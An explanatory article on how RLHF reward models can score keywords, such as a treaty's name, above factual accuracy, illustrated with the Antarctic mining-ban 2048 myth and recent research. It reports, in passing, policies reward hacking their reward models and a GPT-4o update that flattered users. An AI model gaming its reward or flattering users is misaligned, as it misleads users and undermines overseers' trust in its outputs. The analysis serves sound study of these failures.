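# Why reward models can score keywords above factual accuracy, with an example about Antarctica

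## What is a reward model, and what does its score measure?

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number, or score. Developers train it to predict which of two answers people will prefer. They then train a language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, to produce answers that score highly. People could not grade every answer produced during this training, so the reward model does it instead. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) calls it "a scalable proxy for human preferences".

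The whole method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. In reinforcement learning, a system produces an output, receives a number for it, and adjusts so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. Researchers first combined this with human feedback on simulated robots and Atari games, and later on text summaries. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) traces the ideas behind RLHF to economics, philosophy and optimal control. Winning can supply the number in a game, but most requests to a chatbot have no equivalent. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher quoted by Simon Willison (2024), asked how anyone would give an objective reward for summarizing an article or telling a joke. RLHF instead gets the number from a prediction of what people will like.

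### The training pipeline

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the version that later papers still cite, which OpenAI used to turn the language model GPT-3 into an assistant called InstructGPT. GPT-3 had learned to predict the next word of internet text. Before using human feedback, the team hired about 40 contractors to write good answers to prompts, and trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers on a set of about 13,000 prompts.

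For each of about 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine answers. Each ranking was split into preference pairs, which are two answers to the same prompt with one marked as chosen and the other as rejected. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 such pairs.

The researchers trained the reward model to give the chosen answer in each pair a higher score than the rejected one. It had 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), compared with 175 billion in the largest language model they were training. The smaller size saved computing power, and training a 175-billion-parameter reward model was sometimes unstable.

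In reinforcement learning, the "policy" is whatever produces the outputs, which here is the language model. During training, the policy receives a prompt and writes an answer, the reward model scores the answer, and an algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. No person reads these answers during this process, so unless developers collect new human comparisons, the policy learns about human preferences at this stage only through the reward model's scores.

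That dependence allows reward hacking, in which a policy raises its score through features that do not improve its answers. To limit this, Ouyang and colleagues subtracted a penalty from the reward whenever the policy drifted away from the model that had imitated the contractors. Karpathy thought that developers cannot run RLHF for very long in any case, because the policy soon learns to exploit the reward model.

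### From comparisons to scores

Nobody in this pipeline tells the reward model what score an answer deserves. The contractors only supplied comparisons, so developers need a rule that connects comparisons to scores. Nearly all of them use the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952:

P(first preferred) = σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r₁ and r₂ are the scores of the two answers, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If the scores are equal, the probability that a rater will prefer the first answer is 50%. If the first answer scores 1 point higher, the probability is 1 / (1 + 0.368), or about 73%. A gap of 2 gives 88% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. The gap is also the natural logarithm of the odds, so a lead of 1 point means odds of about 2.7 to 1.

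Training runs the formula in reverse. For each preference pair the developers compute a loss, a number that training tries to make small:

loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

If the chosen answer leads by 1 point, the loss is 0.31. If it trails by 1 point, the loss is 1.31, and the adjustment to the scores is about 2.7 times as large. Minimizing the average loss over many thousands of pairs is logistic regression, the standard statistical method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome, applied to differences between rewards. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes it this way.

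The loss depends only on the difference between two answers' scores, so adding 100 points to both doesn't change the loss. Developers could add a different constant for each prompt, because both answers in a preference pair respond to the same prompt. A score of 4 on a cooking question therefore isn't evidence of a better answer than a score of 1 on a legal question. Ouyang and colleagues shifted their scores so that the contractors' own written answers averaged zero, but that was a convention. For the same reason, *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning for Small-Scale Language Model Agents* (2026) gives reward differences for each of its training set-ups and compares models only under a shared reward model.

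A reward model's scale has no point that separates true answers from false ones. When both answers in a pair are false, one of them is still the chosen answer, and training still pushes its score above the other's. *From Approximation to Emergence* says a reward model is "not an absolute measurement device".

Developers usually judge a reward model by how often it ranks pairs the way the raters did. Ouyang and colleagues found that their contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. In a separate test, reward models predicted the preferences of the contractors whose ratings they were trained on with 72.4% accuracy, and those of other contractors with 69.6%. Newer models do better on cleaner data. In *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, Nikulkov (2026) trained standard reward models on a public preference dataset, and the largest agreed with the dataset's labels on 93.5%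 of the pairs he had set aside for testing. A reward model could reach 100% agreement and still score a false answer higher wherever the labels do.

### Where the number comes from

Developers rarely build a reward model from scratch. They start from a pretrained language model, which reads text in small pieces called tokens and passes them through a stack of layers. At each token it produces a long list of numbers, the hidden state, which encodes the text up to that point. In an ordinary language model a final output layer converts the hidden state into a prediction of the next token, choosing among about 128,000 possibilities in Meta's Llama 3 and about 256,000 in Google's Gemma. To make a reward model, developers remove that layer and install one that returns a single number:

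r = w·h + b

In this formula, h is the hidden state at the last token of the answer, w is a list of learned weights of the same length, and b is a constant. The layer multiplies each entry of h by its weight and adds up the results. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026), which presents a software library for examining the internals of reward models, reports that the list has 4,096 entries in Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2, a widely studied open model. The constant b cancels when we subtract one score from another, so it doesn't affect which answer scores higher.

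The model uses the same weights for every prompt. Anything the network has learned about an answer's accuracy, politeness, length or vocabulary can affect the score only by raising or lowering this one sum, so a gain in one can offset a loss in another. ArmoRM, the other model that Nadaf examined, rates answers on 19 objectives and weights them according to the prompt, but it also produces a single score.

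The score also applies to the whole answer, so a developer can't tell from a low score which sentence caused it. The standard method trains only the output at the final token. Nikulkov found that a standard reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B picked the preferred answer 92.6% of the time from its output at the end of the text, but only 51.1% of the time halfway through, which is close to guessing.

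A reward model scores text using the text itself and what it learned in training, a good deal of which comes from pretraining. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) used ten leading reward models to score every possible one-token reply to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Their earlier work had compared two models from one developer, trained on the same preference data, and found that the one built on Gemma gave its top scores to variants of "Love", while the one built on Llama gave its top scores to variants of "Freedom".

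To check that the starting model caused the gap, the team trained its own reward models on Gemma and Llama with identical data and settings. The gap narrowed early in training and then stopped narrowing. Reducing it substantially took roughly 100,000 preference pairs or more. In a further test with a third model family, Qwen, even 100,000 pairs did not close it.

These experiments concern words for values and do not measure factual knowledge, but they suggest that a reward model reflects more than its raters' choices. A network pretrained on much of the internet also retains many facts when it becomes a reward model, along with associations between words and the kinds of text they appear in. Preference training determines how much each affects the score.

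The reward model does not run searches or open documents, so unless someone pastes a reference text into the prompt, it can only compare an answer with what its weights already encode. It also receives no separate signal for truth during training. Ouyang and colleagues had contractors tick a box when an answer contained made-up information, but their loss function uses only the rankings, so an invented fact affected what the reward model learned only if it changed a contractor's ranking.

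### True, believed and liked

A high score might mean that an answer is true, that a rater would believe it is true, or that a rater would like it. The training data record only what raters liked. Most people mark down an answer they think is wrong, and they are better able to tell whether it is wrong if they know the subject or check. Preference training therefore rewards truth through raters' judgments, which can fail if a rater doesn't notice an error or notices it but likes the answer anyway.

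When raters cannot tell which answer is right, their beliefs are not a reliable guide to the truth. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that preference labels are judgments made under time pressure. A labeler may reward a wrong answer for its confidence. For instance, someone comparing two accounts of who governs Antarctica may pick the one that sounds better informed.

Raters sometimes prefer an answer they know is less accurate, and their instructions can be the reason. Ouyang and colleagues told contractors labeling training data to put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness. A contractor could therefore follow the instructions exactly and choose the answer she knew was less accurate. For the final evaluation, Ouyang and colleagues put truthfulness and harmlessness above helpfulness, because those two are "what we really care about".

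In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and validated their doubts and anger, then withdrew it within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favor agreeable answers. The company thought several changes had combined to cause the problem, so the ratings were probably not the only cause. The post also lists the questions OpenAI tries to cover with its reward signals, with "are the answers correct" listed separately from "do users like them".

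Human preferences can still be a useful guide to truth. InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, although the smallest version did slightly worse than a GPT-3 of the same size. On tasks where the answer should draw only on a text in the prompt, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. Raters can check answers most easily on these tasks because the evidence is in the prompt. InstructGPT also learned from answers written by contractors, so we can't attribute all of the improvement to the reward model.

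Karpathy described the reward model as "just a vibe check". That seems about right for claims that raters have no practical way to verify, but it undersells the reward model where raters can verify what they read.

### LLM judges and rule-based checks

Developers can also produce a reward with an LLM judge, which is a language model prompted to grade answers, whereas a reward model is trained to output a score. Some developers also train the judge to grade. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes these "generative reward models", which write a critique that a further step converts into a score. A judge can give reasons as well as a score, but without documents to consult, it depends on what its weights encode, just as a reward model does.

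LLM judges also supply labels for reward models. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company did this for its reasoning model R1. An earlier DeepSeek model compared the two answers in each pair four times, in random order so that position would not sway the result. The developers averaged the four judgments, dropped pairs without a clear winner, and kept chosen and rejected answers at similar lengths across the dataset. This left 66,000 pairs. The resulting reward model largely predicts another model's preferences, which can still differ from what is true.

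A rule-based check, by contrast, compares the policy's final answer to a mathematics problem with the known result, or runs its code against a set of tests. DeepSeek used such checks for mathematics, code and logic. It avoided neural reward models for those tasks because it had seen policies hack these models during large-scale training. It did use reward models for general requests, but in the last stage of training it applied the preference-based reward only for the final 400 of 1,700 steps, because it had found that longer exposure could lead to reward hacking.

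A sound rule-based check measures correctness directly, but only for aspects of an answer that developers can write as deterministic tests. *GLM-5* (2026), the technical report on a more recent language model, describes a system that combines rules with trained and generative reward models because of this limit. A rule can check a date or a sum, but a paragraph of free prose about a treaty has no single final answer to compare and no test suite to run, so its reward will usually come from a reward model or an LLM judge.

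## How can a false answer about Antarctica outscore a true one?

Suppose a user asks a chatbot, "Does the ban on mining in Antarctica expire in 2048?" The correct answer is no, but many people believe it does, and a false answer can cite the right treaty as easily as a true one. No researcher appears to have published reward-model scores for a question about Antarctica, so the answers below are invented, and their scores are computed from a formula rather than measured on a real model.

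### What the treaties provide

Twelve countries signed the Antarctic Treaty in Washington on December 1, 1959, and it took effect on June 23, 1961. It covers the area south of 60 degrees South. It reserves Antarctica for peaceful purposes, bans nuclear explosions there and freezes territorial claims (United Nations, *The Antarctic Treaty*, 1959). None of its fourteen articles deals with mining.

The mining ban comes from a later agreement, the Protocol on Environmental Protection to the Antarctic Treaty, usually called the Madrid Protocol. Countries adopted it on October 4, 1991, and it took effect on January 14, 1998. Article 7 has no end date and reads, "Any activity relating to mineral resources, other than scientific research, shall be prohibited" (*1991 Protocol on Environmental Protection to the Antarctic Treaty*, Centre for International Law).

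The year 2048 comes from Article 25. Once the Protocol has been in force for fifty years, any Consultative Party (a country entitled to take part in decisions at the Treaty's meetings) may request a conference to review how the Protocol is working. The Australian Antarctic Program's *Twenty five years of the Protocol on Antarctic environmental protection* says that people often wrongly expect an automatic review in 2048.

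Even a review conference could not easily lift the ban. A majority of the Protocol's parties would have to adopt the change, including three-quarters of the 26 countries that were Consultative Parties in 1991. It would take effect only after three-quarters of the current Consultative Parties had ratified it, including all 26 original ones. Article 25 also keeps the ban in place until a binding legal system for regulating mining is in force. Before 2048, all Consultative Parties must agree to any change to the Protocol.

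The ban could still weaken after 2048. If a review conference adopts an amendment and it has not taken effect within three years, any party may give notice that it is leaving the Protocol, and it leaves two years later. If a conference adopted an amendment in 2048, the first departure could therefore come in 2053. Daily Maverick's *45th Antarctic Treaty Consultative Meeting*, a South African news report, criticizes the architects of these laws for not stressing that the ban is open to pressure. But the ban continues if countries do nothing, which would not be true of a ban that expired.

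The 1959 Treaty has a similar clause, which has allowed Consultative Parties to request a review conference since June 1991. The Treaty is still in force 35 years later. *Decisions at the end of the world* (van Elteren, 2026) describes this year's meeting of the Treaty's members in Hiroshima, where China, with Russia's support, blocked special protection for the emperor penguin even though an overwhelming majority wanted it.

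The belief that the ban runs out in 2048 is so common that officials keep correcting it. The Secretariat of the Antarctic Treaty calls it "a misinterpretation" in *The Protocol on Environmental Protection to the Antarctic Treaty*. Daily Maverick reports that the treaty countries also warned against the myth in their 2023 Helsinki Declaration. In *The Madrid Protocol*, the Australian Antarctic Program traces the idea of a "50-year ban" to the review provisions.

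An answer that names the Madrid Protocol may still be wrong about 2048, because people who say the mining ban ends that year often name the Protocol correctly. CleanTechnica's *Antarctic Treaty Protocol On Environmental Protection Bans Fossil Fuel & Mineral Exploitation* (2018) gives both its full and its popular name, then says that it banned mining "until 2048". The research paper *A pragmatic approach to sovereignty on Mars* (2015) also names the Protocol, but describes it as essentially a 50-year moratorium. It says that a three-quarters majority could overturn the ban after 2048, and leaves out the requirement that all 26 original Consultative Parties ratify the change.

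### Four answers and a toy reward

The four answers in this table combine a true or false claim with either the treaty's name or a plain phrase:

| | Answer | True? | Names the treaty? | Computed score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Under the Madrid Protocol, the ban continues after 2048 unless countries change it. | Yes | Yes | 1.80 |
| B | Under the current rules, the ban continues after 2048 unless countries change it. | Yes | No | 0.41 |
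| C | Under the Madrid Protocol, the ban expires in 2048 unless countries renew it. | No | Yes | 1.39 |
| D | Under the current rules, the ban expires in 2048 unless countries renew it. | No | No | 0 |

Each answer has thirteen words, mentions 2048 and ends with a condition. Answer C names the right treaty and is wrong only about what the treaty provides.

The scores come from a toy reward with two inputs:

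r = 0.41 × T + 1.39 × N

T is 1 if the answer is true and 0 if false, and N is 1 if the answer names the treaty and 0 if not. The weights would fit raters who, all else equal, choose the true answer 60% of the time and the answer that names the treaty 80% of the time. A real reward model has no label for truth, so the formula is only a simplified stand-in for a model that has learned to give some weight to truth and more to the treaty's name.

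Answer C, the false one, scores 0.98 points higher than answer B. Under the Bradley–Terry model, that gap means a predicted 73% chance that a rater will prefer C.

The toy reward gives points for truth. Correcting C's error turns it into A and adds 0.41 points. A has the highest score of the four, so a developer who could choose among all of them would get a true answer that names the treaty. But naming the treaty adds more than three times as many points as being true, so C scores 0.98 points higher than B despite its error. A false answer that names the treaty will outscore a true one that doesn't whenever the name has more weight than truth, however much weight truth has.

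### Why the toy model is still 75% accurate

A developer might test this reward by comparing each true answer with each false one:

| True answer | False answer | Score gap | Predicted chance that a rater prefers the true answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | C | 0.41 | 60% |
| A | D | 1.80 | 86% |
| B | D | 0.41 | 60% |
| B | C | −0.98 | 27% |

The model ranks three of the four pairs correctly, for an accuracy of 75%. But the treaty's name accounts for most of the variation in its scores, so this accuracy doesn't show that the model mostly tracks the truth.

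Accuracy doesn't show this because it depends only on which answer scores higher, not by how much. If we cut the weight on truth from 0.41 to 0.01, the model still gets three of the four pairs right. With no weight on truth, A ties with C and B ties with D, and accuracy falls to 50% if we count each tie as half a success. Accuracy reaches 100% only when the weight on truth exceeds 1.39. A model that gets 75% on these four pairs could therefore give truth almost no weight or nearly as much weight as the name.

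*From Approximation to Emergence* recommends checking a reward model's accuracy, its calibration, and its effects on later training. A model is well calibrated if, when it predicts a 73% chance that raters will prefer one answer to another, they do so about 73% of the time. Checking calibration would not catch the problem here if raters chose C over B 73% of the time.

The 75% also depends on which pairs the developer includes. The toy model would get 100% on a test of only pairs like A and C, where the answers share a style but differ in truth, and 0% on a test of only pairs like B and C.

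Some real tests may contain mostly the easier kind. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) describes how the factuality section of RewardBench 2, a set of tests for reward models, was built. The prompts came from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the chosen answers normally and was told to include subtle factual errors in the rejected ones. The builders assigned a label only when two LLM judges agreed. Since one model wrote both answers, they probably have similar tone and detail, as A and C do. If so, a reward model that overvalued official names could do well on this test.

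The audit also shows how hard it is to decide which answer should count as true. It used item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing, to find questions with suspect labels. About half of the factuality cases it discusses were in fact mislabeled. One prompt asked for a comparison of PDAs (handheld computers) from 1985 and 1988. The chosen answer kept to those years but invented the specifications, while a rejected answer explained that the term "PDA" was too modern and gave correct specifications for a device from 1984.

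In some of the other cases, the chosen answer was correct, but the language models voted for a smoother rejected answer. That resembles C beating B, although many things besides naming a treaty can make an answer smoother.

### What the two-by-two design isolates

The four answers combine each version of one feature with each version of the other, which gives two counterfactual pairs for each feature. A and B differ only in the treaty's name, as do C and D, and the gap is 1.39 in both pairs. A and C differ only in the claim, as do B and D, and the gap is 0.41 in both pairs.

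Measuring each effect twice shows whether one feature changes the effect of the other. This can't happen in the toy formula, which adds the two effects, but it might in a real reward model. The words "Madrid Protocol" could help the network use what it learned about the agreement in pretraining, in which case the gap between A and C would be larger than the gap between B and D. The name would then help the model separate true claims from false ones, and a developer who removed its influence entirely would lose that benefit.

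If the developer had scored only B and C, the result would be one number, 0.98, which equals the weight on the name minus the weight on truth. Many pairs of weights give that number, such as 0.98 for the name and 0 for truth, or 2.98 for the name and 2 for truth.

The name could also add nothing to the score, and truth could lower it by 0.98. That reward model would have learned the 2048 myth and would score the false claim higher however it was worded. This is a realistic possibility because the myth appears in print so often, and reducing the influence of treaty names would not fix it. The two problems can be told apart by comparing answers B and D, neither of which names the treaty. The toy model scores B, the true claim, above D, while a model that had learned the myth would score D higher.

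Answers that people or chatbots write without these controls usually differ in several ways at once. Someone who knows the Protocol's name may also give its date and an article number, write more and sound more certain. If C had been a confident paragraph about Article 25 and B had been "I don't think so", the score gap would have combined the effects of the name, length, confidence and detail. *From Approximation to Emergence* gives a similar example, in which the chosen answer is more cautious and acknowledges uncertainty, while the rejected one is shorter and omits a critical caveat. A single label doesn't show which difference decided the choice. The four Antarctica answers avoid most of this problem because they are otherwise nearly identical.

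Comparing these answers does not rule out every alternative explanation. The true answers contain "continues" and the false ones contain "expires", and a real reward model might just favor the word "continues". A developer could check this by adding a question about an agreement that does expire, so that the true answer contains "expires". The name "Madrid Protocol" is also more specific than "current rules", so the comparison cannot show whether a model is responding to this treaty or to any official-sounding name. Adding versions that cite an unrelated or invented treaty would help distinguish these possibilities.

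*Truthful or Fabricated?* (2025) used a similar approach on a real reward model. Its prompts gave a language model access to a mathematics book and told it not to use the solutions. For each of 200 examples, the researchers had Llama 3.3 70B write three answers: a wrong one that did not acknowledge the solutions, a correct one that did not acknowledge them, and a correct one that did. They scored all three with a reward model built on Gemma. The paper concluded that reward models can encourage explanations that misrepresent how a model reached its answer. The comparison did not include a wrong answer that acknowledged the solutions, so it could not show whether the effect of acknowledging them depended on the answer being correct.

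### Possibility and frequency

This constructed example shows that a reward model can give positive weight to truth, rank most true answers above false ones, and still score a false answer above a true one because the false one names a treaty. Its weights are invented, so it cannot show how often this happens. To estimate that, researchers would have to score similar sets of answers to many questions with several real reward models.

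The closest published test had a more reassuring result. Nikulkov asked "What is the capital of Italy?" and scored five answers with a reward model built on Qwen3-32B, which he had trained to give meaningful scores partway through an answer as well as at the end. "Rome" alone received the highest final score. Adding the true detail "also known as The Eternal City" lowered the score at first, but it then partly recovered. Adding a false detail, such as "also known as The City of Love", also lowered the score.

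However, Italy's capital is one of the easiest facts for a model to learn, and there is no popular myth about it. All five answers also included the word "Rome", so the test never compared a false answer full of impressive detail with a plain true one. It therefore doesn't show whether a real reward model would score C above B.

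## Why does training on preferences teach keywords?

The toy reward gave an answer 1.39 points for naming the treaty and 0.41 for being true. Both numbers follow from the standard training loss and how often raters choose each kind of answer.

### Deriving the weights

Take pairs that differ only in whether an answer names the treaty, such as A and B, and suppose raters choose the answer with the name 80% of the time. Let w be the number of points the reward model adds for the name. The score gap in each pair is then w, and the average loss is

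L(w) = −0.8 log σ(w) − 0.2 log σ(−w)

The 0.8 term covers the pairs in which raters chose the answer with the name, and the 0.2 term covers the rest. The slope of L is σ(w) − 0.8, so the loss is lowest where σ(w) = 0.8. At that point the model's predicted probability matches what the raters do, and

w = ln(0.8 / 0.2) = ln 4 ≈ 1.39

If raters choose the true answer in 60% of pairs that differ only in truth, the same steps give ln(0.6 / 0.4) = ln 1.5 ≈ 0.41. Including the name multiplies an answer's odds of being chosen by 4, and being true multiplies them by 1.5. C's odds against B are therefore 4 to 1.5, which gives the 73% chance stated earlier.

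In this calculation, a feature's weight depends only on how consistently raters choose answers that have it, not on how much the feature matters. A cue is a feature, such as the treaty's name, that changes the score whether or not the answer is true. A cue therefore outweighs truth whenever raters respond to it more reliably than to truth.

Truth can get a small weight even if every rater cares about it. Suppose 20% of raters know what happens in 2048 and always choose the true answer, while the others guess. The true answer then wins 60% of the time: 20% from those who know and 40% from lucky guesses. For truth to win 80% of the time, as the name does, 60% of raters would have to know. The additive formula is only an approximation here. If the raters who don't know choose C over B 80% of the time because of the name, C wins 64% of the votes, which is less than the 73% the formula predicts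 but still a clear majority.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) gives a more general version of this result for a different trait, agreement with the user. It assumes unlimited data and a reward model that can fit them perfectly. Under the Bradley–Terry model, raters' average log-odds of preferring the agreeing answer then determine whether the reward favors agreement.

A reward model can give a cue more weight than truth for four reasons. Raters may be unable to check a claim, the cue may usually accompany good answers, the cue may be easier to learn than the fact, or the model may not have learned the fact.

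### Raters who cannot check

Two public collections of votes show how much raters' knowledge might matter. In one, Search Arena, people typed their own questions, read answers from two anonymous chatbots with web search, and voted for one. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) fitted a Bradley–Terry model to about 12,000 of these votes, with extra terms for features of the answers. The fitted weights play the same role as 1.39 and 0.41, but they come from real votes and are on a different scale.

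For about 800 conversations, the researchers also had a language model check whether each cited web page supported the claim it was cited for. Supporting citations had a weight of 0.29 and irrelevant ones 0.27. An increase of one unit in either on the study's normalized scale raises an answer's chance of winning from 50% to about 57%. Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect. Voters seem to have rewarded citations without checking whether they supported the claims.

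Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SciArena*, ran a similar comparison on questions about scientific literature. Their initial voters were 102 researchers, each with at least two peer-reviewed publications and an hour of training. Supporting citations had a weight of 0.155, and irrelevant or contradicting ones −0.154. The number of citations had a weight of only 0.039, compared with 0.209 on Search Arena.

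Expertise is a plausible reason for the difference, but the two platforms also differed in their questions and in how they formatted answers. Both analyses are correlational, so they can't show that adding a bad citation would change any particular vote.

Researchers often call cues like these "spurious". *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for features with no causal relation to the human labels. A treaty's name would not be spurious in that sense if it does sway raters. A reward model that had learned only the causes of human preference would still reward the name, and more votes from the same raters would only make the estimate of 1.39 more precise.

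### Cues that accompany good answers

A reward model can also learn to reward a keyword when raters always recognize the truth. Suppose that in every training pair, as in A and D, one answer is true and names the treaty while the other is false and doesn't. If raters choose A 86% of the time, the loss requires only that the two weights add up to about 1.80.

The model could give all 1.80 points to truth, in which case B would beat C by 1.80, or all of them to the name, in which case C would beat B by 1.80. Both versions fit these pairs equally well, and only a comparison such as B with C could distinguish them.

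Jia and Wu (2026), in *Correct Labels Are Not Enough*, tested what networks do when a cue always marks the correct answer. They trained three language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on multiple-choice commonsense questions. Every label in the training data was correct, and the text "(Reward: 5)" always appeared beside the correct option and "(Reward: 0)" beside the others.

At test time, the researchers moved "(Reward: 5)" to a wrong option, and the models chose that option on 97% to 100% of questions. Models trained without the annotations chose it on only 12% to 16%. The nonsense word "Florp" had almost the same effect, so the word "Reward" was not responsible. With no annotations, the models still answered 72% to 78% of questions correctly, so an ordinary accuracy test would have missed the problem.

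The effect depended on how reliably the cue had marked the right answer in training. On a set of science questions, one model followed a misleading cue 5% of the time if the cue had been right in half of the training examples, and 95% of the time if it had been right in all of them. Jia and Wu tested language models that choose answers, not reward models that score them, and their cue was an artificial tag. But they found a similar dependence in one model after direct preference optimization, which trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model.

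In real preference data, cues and quality overlap less neatly. The dataset behind many open reward models is Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless collection of about 160,000 preference pairs. Riggs's *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) looked inside a reward model trained on this collection and found, among other things, that web addresses lowered the score. In a comment on the post, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist counted how often two strings appeared in only one answer of a pair:

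| String | Only in the chosen answer | Only in the rejected answer | Share chosen | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "https://" | 199 | 940 | 17% | −1.55 |
| "I don't know" | 165 | 230 | 42% | −0.33 |

The last column applies the formula used for the toy weights. A reward model that always marked down the answer with a web address would be right on 83% of the pairs in the "https://" row, so training could teach it to penalize web addresses. A web address looks like a sign of sourcing, as a treaty's name does, but in this collection it appears more often in losing answers.

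But these pairs differ in many other ways, so −1.55 is not the effect of adding a link to an answer. The chatbots that wrote the answers may often have made up their links, which would give raters good reason to reject those answers. The counts also don't show how the reward model scores the 199 exceptions. nostalgebraist pointed out that it might get them wrong, or get them right because other features outweigh the penalty. Riggs replied that the data were inconsistent and that this reward model, built on the older language model GPT-J, was weak.

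In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025) measured what a different reward model had learned from the same collection. They had GPT-4 Turbo label the answers for 19 features, then estimated how many points each feature added to the score. Eloquence added 1.40 points before the model was trained on the collection, an effect it could have learned from three earlier datasets, and 0.81 points afterward. The weight on harmlessness, which the collection was built to teach, rose from −0.85 to 2.09. So preference training can also shrink a cue's weight when the data reward something else more consistently.

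The trained model still scored the rejected answer higher in 26% of pairs. Some of the human labels for those pairs were doubtful. GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the human label in 86% of the pairs where the model scored the chosen answer higher both before and after training, but in only 34% of the pairs where the model scored the rejected answer higher both times.

Whether a cue appears to help or hurt an answer can depend on what else the analysis adjusts for. In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) reanalyzed 12,249 of the SciArena votes. Zhao and colleagues had found a small positive weight for the number of citations. After adjusting for length, content and how varied the sources were, Hou and colleagues found that more citations lowered an answer's chance of winning by 3.5 percentage points per standard deviation, while more varied sources raised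 it by 1.8 points. The number of citations may have looked helpful in the earlier analysis because it stood in for variety.

### Cues that are easier to learn

When the training data doesn't distinguish a cue from the truth, what the reward model learns depends on which one it can use more easily. The model's final layer computes the score from the hidden state. If the hidden state encodes "names a treaty" strongly and "is true" faintly, training will adjust the weight on naming a treaty faster than the weight on being true.

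In the toy example, suppose the training pairs all resemble A and D, only the final layer learns, and its weights start at zero. Each weight then grows in proportion to the strength of its signal. A feature's contribution to the score is its weight times its signal, so it grows with the square of the signal's strength. If the name's signal is twice as strong as truth's, the name contributes four times as much, about 1.44 of the 1.80 points compared with 0.36 for truth. C would then beat B by 1.08 points even though no rater had chosen a false answer for its treaty name.

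A cue also recurs far more often than a fact. Knowing that the Antarctic mining ban has no end date helps with a handful of questions, while a rule such as "prefer answers that name an official document" could help with thousands of questions about law, medicine or history. Each preference pair for those questions adjusts the same weight.

Jia and Wu hypothesize that training may favor the cue because following it is simpler than solving the task, but they did not measure simplicity. One of their results fits this hypothesis. Once the cue was removed, models trained with a perfectly reliable cue scored only 32% to 41% on grade-school mathematics problems, compared with 81% to 87% for models whose cue had been right half the time. The perfect cue seems to have made doing the mathematics less necessary during training, although the common-sense models showed no similar drop.

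### What reward models memorize

Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, studied which preference pairs a reward model learns individually and which it predicts from general rules. They trained the same small reward model, built on Llama 3.2 1B, on 25 overlapping subsets of each of two datasets. Each pair was in the training data for 20 runs and absent for the other 5. The researchers defined memorization as a difference:

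memorization = average P(human choice) when trained on the pair − average P(human choice) when not

A pair has a value near 0 if the model predicts it well whether or not it was trained on that pair. A value near 1 means that the model gets the pair right only if it was trained on it.

One dataset, PRISM, has about 58,000 pairs with answers from 21 chatbots. The other, the English part of Community Alignment, has about 137,000 pairs with answers from one chatbot. The reward models chose the human favorite in 63% of validation pairs for PRISM and 69% for Community Alignment. Those figures were 2 or 3 points below their peak because the researchers kept training past the best stopping point to study memorization.

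They then trained a second, smaller network to predict each pair's memorization from dozens of features, and used a standard attribution method to estimate each feature group's contribution. In PRISM, the identity of the chatbots that wrote the answers contributed most, at 0.45 on average. The strength of the user's preference contributed 0.25, and length and complexity together contributed 0.20. The reward model was never given the chatbots' names, so it must have learned their characteristic styles.

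In Community Alignment, which has no differences between chatbots to exploit, the strength of preference contributed most, followed by user characteristics. The user effect came mainly from people with less formal education, nearly all of whom had joined in a second wave of recruitment. Verhoeven and colleagues found no difference in these users' English or choice of topics, and concluded that the models had memorized a byproduct of how the dataset was collected.

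The results on length are the most relevant to the choice between B and C. In PRISM, length and complexity contributed 0.36 to predictions of how well the reward model did on pairs it had not seen, but only 0.15 for pairs it had trained on. The model had apparently learned that longer, more complex answers are usually preferred, and memorized the exceptions individually. The most heavily memorized pairs tended to have very short chosen answers, some only one word. A developer could therefore add many pairs in which a plain true answer is preferred, see the reward model fit every one, and still find that it scores an answer like C above one like B on a new question.

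The study provides little evidence that names alone have a strong effect. Its closest feature to naming a treaty was the number of named entities in an answer. This contributed only 0.03 to predictions about unseen pairs in PRISM, compared with 0.16 for the number of distinct words. The feature counts names whether or not they suit the question, and none of the features recorded whether an answer was true.

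All of these figures describe associations. The second network explained 39% of the variation in memorization in PRISM and about a third in Community Alignment. The estimates are noisy because each pair had only five held-out runs. A smaller repeat with a 3-billion-parameter model gave similar results, but many current reward models are larger.

### When the reward model does not know the fact

Better raters can't fully solve the problem, because a reward model can only reward truth that it can recognize. Suppose every rater is an expert who always chooses the true answer, but the reward model can't determine whether the mining ban expires. For a new pair like A and C, its best prediction is that each answer has a 50% chance of being chosen. For B and C, it can use only the name to predict the choice.

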